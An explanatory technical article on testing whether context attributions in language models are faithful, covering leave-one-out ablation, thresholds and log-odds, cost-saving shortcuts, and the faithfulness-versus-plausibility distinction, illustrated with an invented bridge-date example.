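# Ground truth from removing one source at a time: how to test whether context attributions are faithful

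## What it means for a source to matter to a statement

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Many systems give the model extra material along with the user's question, such as search results, a company's files or an article the user has pasted in. This material is called the context, and context attribution is the task of finding which parts of it led the model to write a particular thing. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named the task and showed some of its uses. A reader can check a claim against the passage it came from. An engineer can trace a wrong answer to the sentence the model misinterpreted. A security team can look for instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. In the paper's tests, the method ranked such instructions as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of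 the time.

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They conclude that every method makes assumptions about what importance is, including what it means for part of the input to be absent. Anyone testing a method therefore has to decide first what it means for a part to matter, and then needs a ground truth, which is an independent record of which parts mattered.

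### From tokens to the probability of a statement

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If C is the context, Q the user's question and R a response with tokens r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

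p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Long responses have very small probabilities, so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithm of 0.36 is about −1.02.

A tester can compute this number for any text and any context, so they can hold the model's response fixed, change the context and see how much less probable the same words become. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) uses this method to study search systems and points out that it avoids generating new text, which is slow. The method requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not expose.

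Attribution usually concerns only part of a response, called a statement, which can be any unbroken run of tokens, such as a sentence or a phrase. Its probability depends on the context, the question and whatever the model wrote before it. That earlier text stays in place when a source is removed, so if the model wrote a year two sentences earlier, it is likely to repeat that year whatever the context contains. The statement's length also matters. A sentence that answers a factual question may have a dozen tokens, only one of which states the fact, and the other eleven can be nearly as probable without the evidence as with it.

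A source is one removable piece of the context. The tester chooses whether that piece is a word, a sentence, a paragraph or a document. Retrieved documents come with natural boundaries, but the tester has to decide how to divide a free-form prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences. In one of their examples, a context about the weather in Antarctica has 98 sentences, and two of them account for most of the model's answer.

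An invented example shows how these terms fit together. A user asks when the old harbour bridge in Tarnwick opened. Neither the town nor the bridge exists, so the model cannot have learned the date in training. The context has five sources:

- s1: The Merrow Bridge opened to traffic in 1931.
- s2: People in Tarnwick call the Merrow Bridge the old harbour bridge.
- s3: Before the bridge, a ferry carried passengers and livestock across the river.
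- s4: Tarnwick holds a kite festival every May.
- s5: A county guidebook gives 1934 as the year the Merrow Bridge opened.

The statement is the model's answer, "The old harbour bridge opened in 1931." Source s1 gives the year, and s2 connects the bridge in the question with the bridge in s1. Source s3 gives related history but no date, s4 is unrelated, and s5 conflicts with s1.

### What an attribution method produces

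An attribution method takes the list of sources and returns one number for each, with a higher number for a source that the method rates as more important to the statement. For the bridge it would return five numbers. The numbers alone do not separate relevant sources from irrelevant ones; somebody has to add a cutoff. The main families of method get their numbers in different ways:

- Attention weights are quantities inside the model that govern how strongly each earlier token feeds into the current step. A method of this kind adds up the weight that falls on each source.
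- Gradient methods compute how sharply the statement's log-probability would respond to a tiny change in the model's numerical representation of a source.
- Text similarity compares the wording or meaning of each source with the statement and ignores the model that wrote it.
- Repeated ablation removes sources, one at a time or in random groups, and measures the statement's probability again each time. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, fits a simple linear formula to the results of such removals.
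- The model's own citations are references that it writes into its answer because its training or its instructions call for them.

Each family of methods that needs less computation has a known weakness. Attention came close to ContextCite on one of the two models that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested but did badly on the other. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that some words with high attention have little effect on the output. Text similarity does not separate influence from relevance to the question. In the bridge example, s5 closely resembles the statement because both concern the opening year of the same bridge, but s5 supports a different year.

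A model's own citations may be the least reliable evidence of where its answer came from, though they look like the most direct. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant document, then swapped internal states between the two runs to find which ones controlled the citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. If the citation recorded where the answer came from, one would expect the internal state at the point where the model produced the answer to be among the main influences, but it was not. Asking the model afterwards where its answer came from has a similar problem. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), changing or deleting the stored trace of the document after the model had answered never altered the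 model's report, but swapping in the stored trace of another run's question and answer did.

### Causing a statement and supporting it

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, noticed that two research communities used "attribution" to mean different things. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement, whether they contain it word for word, paraphrase it or logically imply it. The same sources would support the statement if another model had written it. Contributive attribution identifies sources that caused the model to make the statement, so it requires comparing what the model did with what it would have done without them. Worledge and colleagues define it formally for training data, comparing the model with one trained without the source. In an appendix, they suggest a version for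 contexts, which keeps the model the same and removes the source from the prompt.

They also distinguish two ways of measuring the difference. A tester can measure how much the probability of the original output changes, or check whether the new output means the same thing. Suppose a model says the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres. If it answers "at least 3,000 kilometres" once the source is removed, the meaning has changed and the source contributed. If it answers "3,475,000 metres", the meaning is the same, even though the probability of the original wording may have fallen a lot.

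When a model misreads a source, the source can cause a statement without supporting it. Suppose an article reports 40,000 visitors to a museum in its opening month, and the model writes that the museum has 40,000 visitors a year. No sentence in the article supports the statement, so a corroborative method has nothing to return. A contributive method should return the sentence about the opening month, because the model probably would not have produced the figure without it. A reader who sees that sentence next to the statement can spot the mistake.

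The opposite case is at least as common. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that is asked to name the capital of Germany and given a document stating that it is Berlin. The model already knows this. If it answers from memory and then cites the document, the document supports the answer but did not cause it. They call this post-rationalization, and in their experiment it accounted for up to 57% of citations. They define a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The museum sentence fails that test, although it is the source that a contributive method should find.

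### Faithful and plausible attributions

An attribution can look convincing and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will trust it.

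An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning.

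They conclude that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of an explanation nor human-made answer keys. People cannot see what the model did, and if they could, they would not need the explanation. An answer key also reflects what its makers think the model *should* have relied on, while a faithful method has to explain mistakes as well as correct answers. These objections don't apply to corroborative attribution, because support is a relation between two texts and a person can read both.

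Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always diverge on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather know how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs. Researchers do not all use the term the same way, however. Wallat and colleagues note that earlier work used "faithfulness" for whether a cited document supports the answer, which is the corroborative question.

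### Three kinds of ground truth

One kind of ground truth comes from people who mark the evidence. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) uses seven datasets with 3,279 questions in which annotators marked the passages that support the correct answer. Testing against these marks shows whether a method finds the evidence a careful reader would want. In the bridge example, an annotator would probably mark s1 and s2, whether or not the model had used them. Cheng and colleagues say they aim to find such evidence, not what influenced the model. Their method still finds the marked evidence when the model has answered wrongly. That is useful to readers, but in those cases the marked passages may have had little to do with the model's answer, so a perfect score against them would not show that the method is faithful.

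A tester can also plant or alter the evidence. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) take a value, usually a date, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it throughout the passages with a false one and ask the question again. If the new answer contains the false value, the model relied on the context; if it contains the original, the model relied on memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory. They also tested the usual automatic check, in which a second model judges whether a passage supports the claim. When given one claim from memory and one from the context, the check correctly distinguished them between 45% and 55% of the time, about as often as chance.

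This kind of test shows where a particular value came from. Abbas and colleagues change the value in every passage at once, so their labels show whether the answer came from the context or from memory, but not which passage it came from. In the bridge example, a tester could change 1931 to 1958 in s1 alone, and an answer of 1958 would show that the year came from s1. Tests that plant evidence also need a control. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) points out that a model may cite a doctored passage that it would have cited anyway, so the tester must subtract the rate at which the model cites the passage without the plant. A model also may not need a particular source that contains the evidence. *Learning What Matters* (2026) uses tasks in which certain records determine the answer by construction, and finds that hiding such a record may change nothing if another one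 carries the same information.

The remaining option is to remove a source and measure how much less probable the model's exact words become. This answers the contributive question with a number for every source, and it requires no annotators or invented facts. Removing s1 should make 1931 less probable, and removing s4 should do almost nothing. The statement may also depend on s2, even though s2 contains no year, because without it the model has to guess that the user means the Merrow Bridge. Removing s5 could make the statement *more* probable, since the rival date would be gone, so a source can also matter by making the statement less likely.

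Abbas and colleagues object that a contribution to a statement's probability is not the same as its origin. If another passage or the model's memory can supply the same value, removing the source hardly lowers the probability, whichever of them the model used. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trace part of the difficulty to the word "contribute", which can refer to the text of a source or to the knowledge in it. Their example is a sentence that correctly says a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. A model that learned this in training may give the same answer without the sentence, so the sentence gets a low score even though it supports the answer. That score is correct as a measure of whether the text changed the output, but it would be a mistake to discard the sentence because of it when looking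 for evidence to keep.

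## Removing a source and measuring the statement again

To build labels by removal, a tester first splits the context into sources, usually with an off-the-shelf program that finds where sentences end. The model reads the full context and the question and writes its response once. The tester stores that response and picks out the statement whose origin is in question. They then delete one source, join the remaining text in its original order, and run the model on the shortened context, the question and the stored response. The model writes nothing in this run, and the tester only reads off the new probability of the statement. They then restore the deleted source and repeat the measurement with the next one removed, until they have covered every source.

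The measurement involves no random sampling, so repeating it should give the same number apart from rounding. Each run also gives a probability for every token of the response, so the same set of runs can be used for every statement in it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues rely on this when they attribute several statements from the same response.

### The leave-one-out effect

With C and Q again standing for the context and the question, let S be the statement and E the part of the response that comes before it. The leave-one-out effect of a source sᵢ is

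effect(sᵢ) = log p(S | C, Q, E) − log p(S | C without sᵢ, Q, E)

The effect is positive if the source made the statement more probable and negative if it made the statement less probable. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses this formula for whole responses, so its E is empty.

In the bridge example, the response begins with the statement "The old harbour bridge opened in 1931", so E is empty there too. Suppose the model gives the statement a probability of 0.80 with all five sources in place. The table below shows invented results for removing each source in turn.

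| Source removed | Content | Probability without it | Effect in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | The Merrow Bridge opened in 1931 | 0.10 | 2.08 |
| s2 | The Merrow Bridge is the old harbour bridge | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| s3 | A ferry ran before the bridge | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| s4 | Tarnwick has a kite festival | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| s5 | A guidebook gives 1934 | 0.96 | −0.18 |

A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72. The difference between the logarithms of two probabilities is the logarithm of their ratio, so the effect of s1 is ln(0.80 / 0.10) = ln 8 = 2.08 nats. Raising e to the power 2.08 gives back the factor of 8. Because only the ratio matters, a fall from 0.008 to 0.001 would also be an effect of 2.08 nats, even though the statement was improbable to begin with.

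Four of the five effects are what a reader would expect, but the effect of s3, the sentence about the ferry, is harder to explain. It gives no date, yet removing it lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.45. We can't tell why from the size of the drop alone. The sentence may make it clearer that the passage is about the history of one particular bridge, or it may be of no use and the change in the text may have disturbed the model.

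Researchers vary the formula in small ways that affect what the labels mean. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which traces the actions of AI agents back to earlier steps in their work, averages the log-probability over the tokens of the output. If the bridge statement has twelve tokens, the effect of s1 shrinks from 2.08 to 0.17 nats per token. Averaging keeps the ranking of the sources and makes long and short statements easier to compare, but it dilutes the effect on the one or two tokens that state the fact. Trinh and colleagues replace negative effects with zero. That suits a search for supporting evidence, but it would make the guidebook in s5, the only source that pulled the model towards a different answer, look as irrelevant as the kite festival.

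### Choosing the unit

The size of a source determines how informative a label can be. Liu and colleagues remove sentences from contexts in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They count about 41 sentences per context, in about 10 paragraphs. For QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, they remove whole paragraphs, and a paper has about 38 of these.

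Removing larger units takes fewer runs but measures only the combined effect of everything in each unit. If s1 and s2 were in one paragraph, removing it would take away both the year and the bridge's local name, and the tester could not tell which had mattered. A paragraph's label therefore can't be applied to each of its sentences.

Removing units smaller than a sentence can leave broken text. Deleting the word "1931" from s1, for example, leaves a sentence that breaks off after "in". Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried single words as sources on DROP, a set of questions that often require counting or comparing numbers in a passage. Their scores predicted the effect of removing random sets of words less accurately than the effect of removing random sets of sentences. They suggest this is because a statement may depend on many separate words, and because words depend on one another far more than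 sentences do.

Removing one sentence can also change the meaning of another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which one sentence places John in Boston, the next places Charlie in New York, and a third says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. A statement about Charlie's trips would become less probable partly because the third sentence changed meaning, but the tester would attribute the whole drop to the second sentence.

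### Deleting, replacing or hiding

The simplest way to remove a source is to delete it, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do, though they note that a placeholder would also work. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) replace the source with the special tokens that normally mark the end of a text. A placeholder keeps the surrounding text where it was and leaves a visible gap between the neighbouring sentences. But the model also processes the placeholder, so the tester measures the combined effect of removing the source and adding something unusual.

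A tester with access to the model's internals can instead hide the source. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) leave the text in the prompt but set its attention weights to zero in every layer, so that no other token can use it. They show that the rest of the computation then matches a run with the source deleted, except that later text keeps its original position numbers instead of moving forward. If the tester deletes s1, the sentence about the bridge's local name becomes the opening of the context, and a model that treats opening sentences differently will respond to that change as well as to the loss of s1.

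Each HotpotQA context consists of short documents with titles above their text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat only the sentences as sources and keep a document's title in the prompt as long as any of its sentences remain. Removing a single sentence therefore removes the title only if the document had no other sentences.

Under this rule, a title never gets a label, even if the model relied on it. A title can also make a sentence look less important. Suppose s1 came from a document with a second sentence and the title "The Merrow Bridge (1931)". Removing s1 would leave the year in the prompt, so the effect might fall from 2.08 nats to almost nothing. Removing the whole document would also remove the title. Two testers who used the same model, question and context could disagree about s1 simply because one removed sentences and the other removed documents.

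### What the model has already written

The formula can hide a source's influence because the earlier part of the response stays in place. Suppose the model's second sentence is "It has carried traffic since 1931." If a tester removes s1 to find out where that sentence came from, the first sentence still contains the year. The probability of the second sentence might fall only from 0.95 to 0.93, an effect of 0.02 nats, which is no more than the effect of the kite festival on the first sentence.

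Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a response that gives a man's year of birth, which the context mentions, and then his age in the next sentence. Attribution finds the source of the first sentence but may find none for the second, because the model can work out the age from the year it has just written.

The 0.02 nats is a direct effect, meaning the influence a source has on the statement while the earlier text stays fixed. The total effect also includes the influence that passes through the earlier text. To measure it, the tester would have to have the model regenerate its first sentence many times without s1, then average the probability of the second sentence across the results.

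In the example, the model writes the first sentence with a probability of 0.80 when it has s1 and 0.10 when it does not. Suppose that it otherwise writes a sentence with a different year, after which "since 1931" has a probability of only 0.02. The average probability of the second sentence is then

- with s1: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.764
- without s1: 0.10 × 0.93 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.111

The total effect is ln(0.764 / 0.111), or about 1.93 nats, nearly a hundred times the direct effect. A tester using the standard formula would mark s1 as irrelevant to a sentence that depends almost completely on it.

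Treating the whole response as one statement avoids part of the problem. Log-probabilities add, so the effect of s1 on both sentences together is the sum of its effects on each, 2.08 + 0.02 = 2.10 nats. The formula assigns almost all of this effect to the sentence where the year first appears. Labels for single sentences therefore favour the first mention of a fact, and a tester who looks only at the last sentence of a long answer can miss most of the sources behind it.

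The problem is larger for models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The final answer often condenses that reasoning, so it may barely depend on the context once the reasoning is in place. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) therefore treat the sentences of the model's reasoning as the sources instead, which they call thought attribution. The tester removes those sentences to see which led to the answer. This traces the answer to the reasoning, but not to the context that the reasoning drew on.

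Walker and Ewetz try to restore the missing steps with a method called CAGE. For each sentence of the response, they score the influence of every earlier sentence, including the model's own. Any attribution method can supply these scores, and removal is one they test. They set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that the weights leading into each sentence add up to 1. These weights form a network of links from the prompt through the response. To find how much a source contributed to a later sentence, they multiply the weights along each path between the two and add up the products.

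For the first sentence about the bridge, the five effects become weights of 0.59 for s1, 0.24 for s2, 0.16 for s3, 0.01 for s4 and 0 for s5. Suppose the second sentence gets 0.95 of its weight from the first sentence and 0.05 directly from s1. Then s1 contributes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.59 = 0.61 to the second sentence, compared with 0.05 if the indirect path is ignored.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on multi-step maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They knew which sentences each problem needed, and measured what proportion of them received between half and one and a half times an even share of the credit. With removal as the scoring method, CAGE raised this proportion from 0.26 to 0.44 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.23 to 0.43 for Qwen 3 8B. Across all models and scoring methods, CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. It also did better in every comparison of how fast the probability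 of the output fell when they deleted the highest-ranked sentences first.

More than half of the needed sentences still fell outside the range. The method also relies on the strong assumptions that influence adds up linearly along paths and that no source has a negative influence on a statement. Walker and Ewetz defend these assumptions as a useful simplification. Their results became much worse when they dropped either the requirement that weights be positive or the requirement that they add up to 1.

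Those same requirements make CAGE a poor source of relevance labels. The guidebook in s5 gets a weight of zero, although it made the statement less probable. The weights into a sentence also always add up to 1, even when every effect is tiny. If the model could produce the bridge's date from its training alone, and each removal changed the statement's log-probability by only a hundredth of a nat, CAGE would still divide full credit among the prompt and the earlier sentences. A direct effect in nats may miss indirect influence, but it can show that no source mattered.

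### The objection from unfamiliar input

Any method that removes part of the input may also leave text unlike anything the model was trained on. If the probability of the statement then falls, the cause may be the unusual input rather than the loss of the source.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, discuss an earlier version of this objection by Hooker and colleagues, who argued that the two causes can't be separated. Hase and colleagues reply that for a given trained model there is nothing to separate, because the change in the input caused the change in the output. They argue that asking what the model would have done if it had been trained on such inputs is asking about a different model.

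Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in its training, the model's behaviour depends heavily on things nobody meant to explain, such as the random numbers it started from. Their example is a model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure how much a word matters, the tester replaces it with a blank marker. Every importance score depends on the model's response to that marker, which is largely accidental because the model never saw the marker while learning the task.

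To test how much the method of removal matters, researchers trained ten copies each of two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random in five different ways and measured how much accuracy remained. They assumed that accuracy would fall less if the altered input was less strange to the model. Accuracy stayed highest when they hid the words from attention or replaced them with the model's own mask token. Deleting the words was up to 4.7 points worse than hiding them, and averaging over plausible replacement words was often more than 10 points worse than the best option.

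That ranking does not carry over to models that write text. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill in masked words, so the mask token is familiar to them. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested Gemma-2b, a small model that predicts the next token. They counted an altered sentence as unfamiliar if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave to 99% of the original sentences. For the standard instruction-following version of the model, erasing words made 20% to 81% of the sentences unfamiliar, depending on which attribution method chose them. Replacing the words with placeholders made 93% to 99.8% unfamiliar. For a version trained further on the task, almost no altered sentences were unfamiliar, however the words were removed.

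These results favour deletion over placeholders for the kind of model most people now use. They also probably overstate the danger for labels made by removing one source at a time. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh removed a tenth or more of the words from single sentences in film reviews, which leaves broken grammar, whereas removing one whole sentence from a context of 40 leaves 39 complete sentences. If the sources are documents from a search engine, the shortened context is what the model would have received if the search had returned one fewer result.

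Damaging the input can still bias even the newest models towards a particular answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from pairs of sentences and asked eight language models whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Many of the models shifted towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer on 87% of the items in one test set, up from 52% with the nouns in place.

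They corrected for the drift by subtracting each answer's average score across all the damaged items. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance accuracy before the correction and 49% after it. For GPT-4o, the correction reduced the loss of accuracy from 28.2 points to 20.9, so about a quarter of the apparent loss of information was only a shift in which answer the model preferred. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes the same distortion in models that read medical images. Covering parts of a scan unrelated to a tumour pushes the model towards "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. The paper proposes a similar remedy, recalibrating the model's output on altered inputs.

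Hase and colleagues preferred to change the model. They added copies of each example to the training data with at least half of the words removed, so that such inputs were no longer unusual for the model. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, made the models up to 22.9 points more robust to removals, and eliminated nearly all the differences between ways of removing words. Retraining is hard to apply to a large model that somebody else has already trained. The labels would also describe the retrained model, while the tester wants to know about the original.

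Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instead had a second model write fluent text to fill the gaps. Only 1% to 11% of the results were out of distribution for the standard model. But the new text adds content of its own, and they trained the second model to write replacements that would change the answer. If such a model replaced s1 with a sentence that dates the bridge to 1958, it would remove s1's support for 1931 and also add a conflicting date. The drop would then be larger than the effect of only removing s1.

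For relevance labels, the first reply by Hase and colleagues is largely sufficient. A label records whether this model would have been less likely to make this statement without the source, and the drop measures that whatever its cause. The objection does cast doubt on the further conclusion that the model used the information in the source. One simple safeguard is to remove sources that cannot matter to the statement. Removing the kite festival sentence changed the log-probability of the bridge statement by 0.03 nats, so losing a sentence seems to have little effect by itself in this context, and the 0.58-nat change from removing the ferry sentence probably reflects more than general disturbance.

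### The cost of one run per source

A context with n sources requires n + 1 runs of the model, one with the full context and one with each source removed. Each run processes almost the whole context, so computation grows with the square of n, and doubling the number of sources roughly quadruples it. In TyDi QA, whose questions come with entire Wikipedia articles, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found an average of 166 sentences per context and a maximum of 872. For a large model, labelling one answer can take far more computation than generating it.

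Liu and colleagues collected several ways to reduce the computation and tested them mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Together, these shortcuts make the measurement more than 300 times faster. Each one affects the labels differently.

The safest way to reduce computation is to reuse stored results. The internal values a model computes for each token don't depend on later tokens, so when the tester removes the thirtieth source, they can reuse the values for the first twenty-nine. In theory this halves the computation, though Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times. The effects should be identical to those from a full computation, and Liu and colleagues found only small differences due to rounding. These could change a source's label only if its effect was almost exactly at the cutoff.

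A second way to reduce the work is to remove whole paragraphs first. The tester measures the effect of each paragraph, keeps the few with the largest effects, perhaps two out of ten, and then removes single sentences from those. This works if the effect of a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of its sentences. On HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two.

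The shortcut can still produce wrong labels. If one sentence in a paragraph supports the statement and another works against it, removing the whole paragraph may have almost no effect, and the tester would discard both sentences. If s1 and s5 shared a paragraph, for example, the rival date would hide part of the contribution of s1. The tester also measures the remaining sentences in a much shorter context, where a sentence that hardly mattered before can become essential because another paragraph that gave the same fact is gone. And because most paragraphs in such a context have effects near zero, a few large effects can produce a high correlation even when the moderate ones, which lie closest to any cutoff, match less well.

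The third way to save computation is to use a smaller model in place of the large one to measure the effects of removing sources. The large model writes the response, and the small one computes how probable that response is with and without each source. On HotpotQA, the effects computed with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.88. Liu and colleagues also tried Mistral 7B in place of the Llama model, and it did somewhat worse than substitutes from the Llama family.

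A correlation of 0.94 is stronger evidence for the small model's rankings than for its yes-or-no labels. If every effect in the small model were half as large as in the large model, the correlation would be 1, but a fixed cutoff would mark fewer sources as relevant. The small model may also tend to mark a source as relevant when the large model would have made the statement without it, because small models have usually memorised fewer facts.

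A tester can limit this by using the small model only to choose candidates and measuring those again with the large one. When Liu and colleagues kept the ten sources that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest, these included 85% of the sources with unusually large effects in the 70-billion-parameter model. Measuring again makes the labels for these ten much more accurate, although the large model reads them without the rest of the context. But the tester still records about one in seven of the sources with unusually large effects as irrelevant, because the small model did not rank them in the top ten.

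Liu and colleagues repeated their main comparison with Qwen 2.5 72B and found nearly the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. Both large models date from 2024, and the correlations of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.88 come from the Llama family on one set of questions. A tester working with a newer or larger model would do well to check the shortcut against exact effects on a sample of contexts before relying on it.

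Liaw and colleagues reduce the number of measurements in a different way, with a mathematical guarantee. They allow a source to be partly removed, on a scale from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully removed). They measure how the log-probability begins to change as they adjust many sources at once in random directions, and from several such measurements they estimate the effect of removing each source completely. For a permitted error of ε, the number of measurements grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε and does not depend on the number of sources. They also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do substantially better.

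The guarantee holds only if the model responds smoothly enough to the dials, and the evidence for that is still slight. Liaw and colleagues tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a single question and twelve short passages, one of which contained the answer. The response did look smooth, as the proof requires. However, they had first identified the passage with the answer, measured its effect exactly and left it in place, then estimated only the effects of the other eleven. They present the experiment as a proof of concept and note that with twelve passages, removing each one in turn may be faster.

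## Choosing how large a change counts as relevant

To turn an effect in nats into a relevance label, we need a threshold. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as relevant to a statement if removing it alone changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least δ, which they set to 2. On the logarithmic scale, this cutoff is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

They applied the rule to responses that Llama-3-8B wrote for 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. In CNN DailyMail, the model had to summarise a news article in up to three sentences. In Natural Questions, it had to answer a Google search query using a Wikipedia article. They treated each sentence of a response as a statement and removed the sentences of the context one at a time. The news articles had about 32 sentences on average and the Wikipedia articles about 103, but usually only a few were relevant to any one statement.

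This result is stronger than it looks in one respect, because most sources failed to meet even a low threshold. A sentence in a summary can easily have 30 tokens, and a factor of two spread over 30 tokens is only 0.023 nats per token. But removing one source at a time misses repeated evidence and indirect influence, so the model may have drawn on more sources than were counted.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues wanted the count because ContextCite's linear formula has one weight per source. If most of these weights are close to zero, a fitting method called LASSO, which sets small weights to exactly zero, can estimate the others from few runs. For the 98 sentences about Antarctica, 32 runs were enough. The exact choice of 2 mattered little because they did not use the labels to grade attribution methods. It matters much more if a tester uses the same rule to create an answer key.

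The rule also counts rises in probability as changes. A probability can fall by any factor, but it can't rise above 1, so only a statement that starts at 0.5 or below can double. Many long sentences do start there, since 30 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of 0.21. The bridge statement starts at 0.80, so it can rise by a factor of at most 1.25. Under this rule, a source that lowers its probability can never count as relevant, even if removing that source would make the statement certain.

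A tester should therefore say whether a source counts as relevant when removing it raises the statement's probability. Most methods give their highest scores to sources that made the statement more probable. If the answer key also marks sources that made it less probable as relevant, a method that correctly ranks those last will lose points.

### Ratios, differences and odds

The table below expresses the effects from the bridge example in four ways. The statement has a probability of 0.80 when all the sources are present, and the last column assumes that the statement is twelve tokens long.

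| Source removed | Factor of change | Fall in probability | Fall in log-odds | Fall in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (opened in 1931) | 8.0 | 0.70 | 3.58 | 0.17 |
| s2 (local name) | 2.3 | 0.45 | 2.01 | 0.07 |
| s3 (ferry) | 1.8 | 0.35 | 1.59 | 0.05 |
| s4 (kite festival) | 1.03 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| s5 (guidebook, 1934) | 1.2 (a rise) | −0.16 | −1.79 | −0.02 |

Only s1 is relevant at δ = 4, while both s1 and s2 are relevant at δ = 2. Lowering δ to 1.5 adds the puzzling sentence about the ferry. Requiring the probability itself to fall by at least 0.3 would also mark these three as relevant.

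For a single statement, all the scales rank the sources in the same order, because the fall on each scale gets larger as the remaining probability gets smaller. The scales can disagree about which sources are relevant when one cutoff is used for statements with different starting probabilities. A fall from 0.008 to 0.001 is the same factor as for s1, but the difference is only 0.007. With a cutoff of 0.3 on the difference, no source could count as relevant to a statement whose probability starts below 0.3, as it does for many long sentences.

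The odds of a statement are its probability divided by the probability of everything else the model might have written, p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose removing a source lowers a statement's probability from 0.99 to 0.90. The log-probability falls by only 0.10 nats, far below the factor-of-two cutoff. The log-odds fall by 2.40, because the chance that the model writes something else rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Whether the source mattered depends on whether the tester cares that the model would very probably have made the statement anyway or that it became ten times as likely to write something else.

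The choice between log-probability and log-odds hardly matters for improbable statements, because 1 − p is close to 1. The fall in probability from 0.008 to 0.001 is 2.08 nats in log-probability and 2.09 in log-odds. For statements with high probability, the choice can change which sources are labeled relevant. In the bridge example, removing the guidebook changes the log-odds more than removing the ferry sentence does, though in the opposite direction. If a source counted as relevant whenever its removal changed the odds by at least a factor of two in either direction, the tester would mark every source except the kite festival.

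Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit their formula to log-odds, which can take any value, because a straight-line formula fitted to probabilities can predict values below 0 or above 1. Cheng and colleagues use both scales. Their leave-one-out scores measure how much the probability of the model's chosen answer falls when a source is removed, while two of the methods they compare with leave-one-out are fitted to log-odds. Mixing scales is fine as long as they only use the scores to rank the sources for each question, but the same cutoff would not work for both kinds of score.

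### The length of the statement

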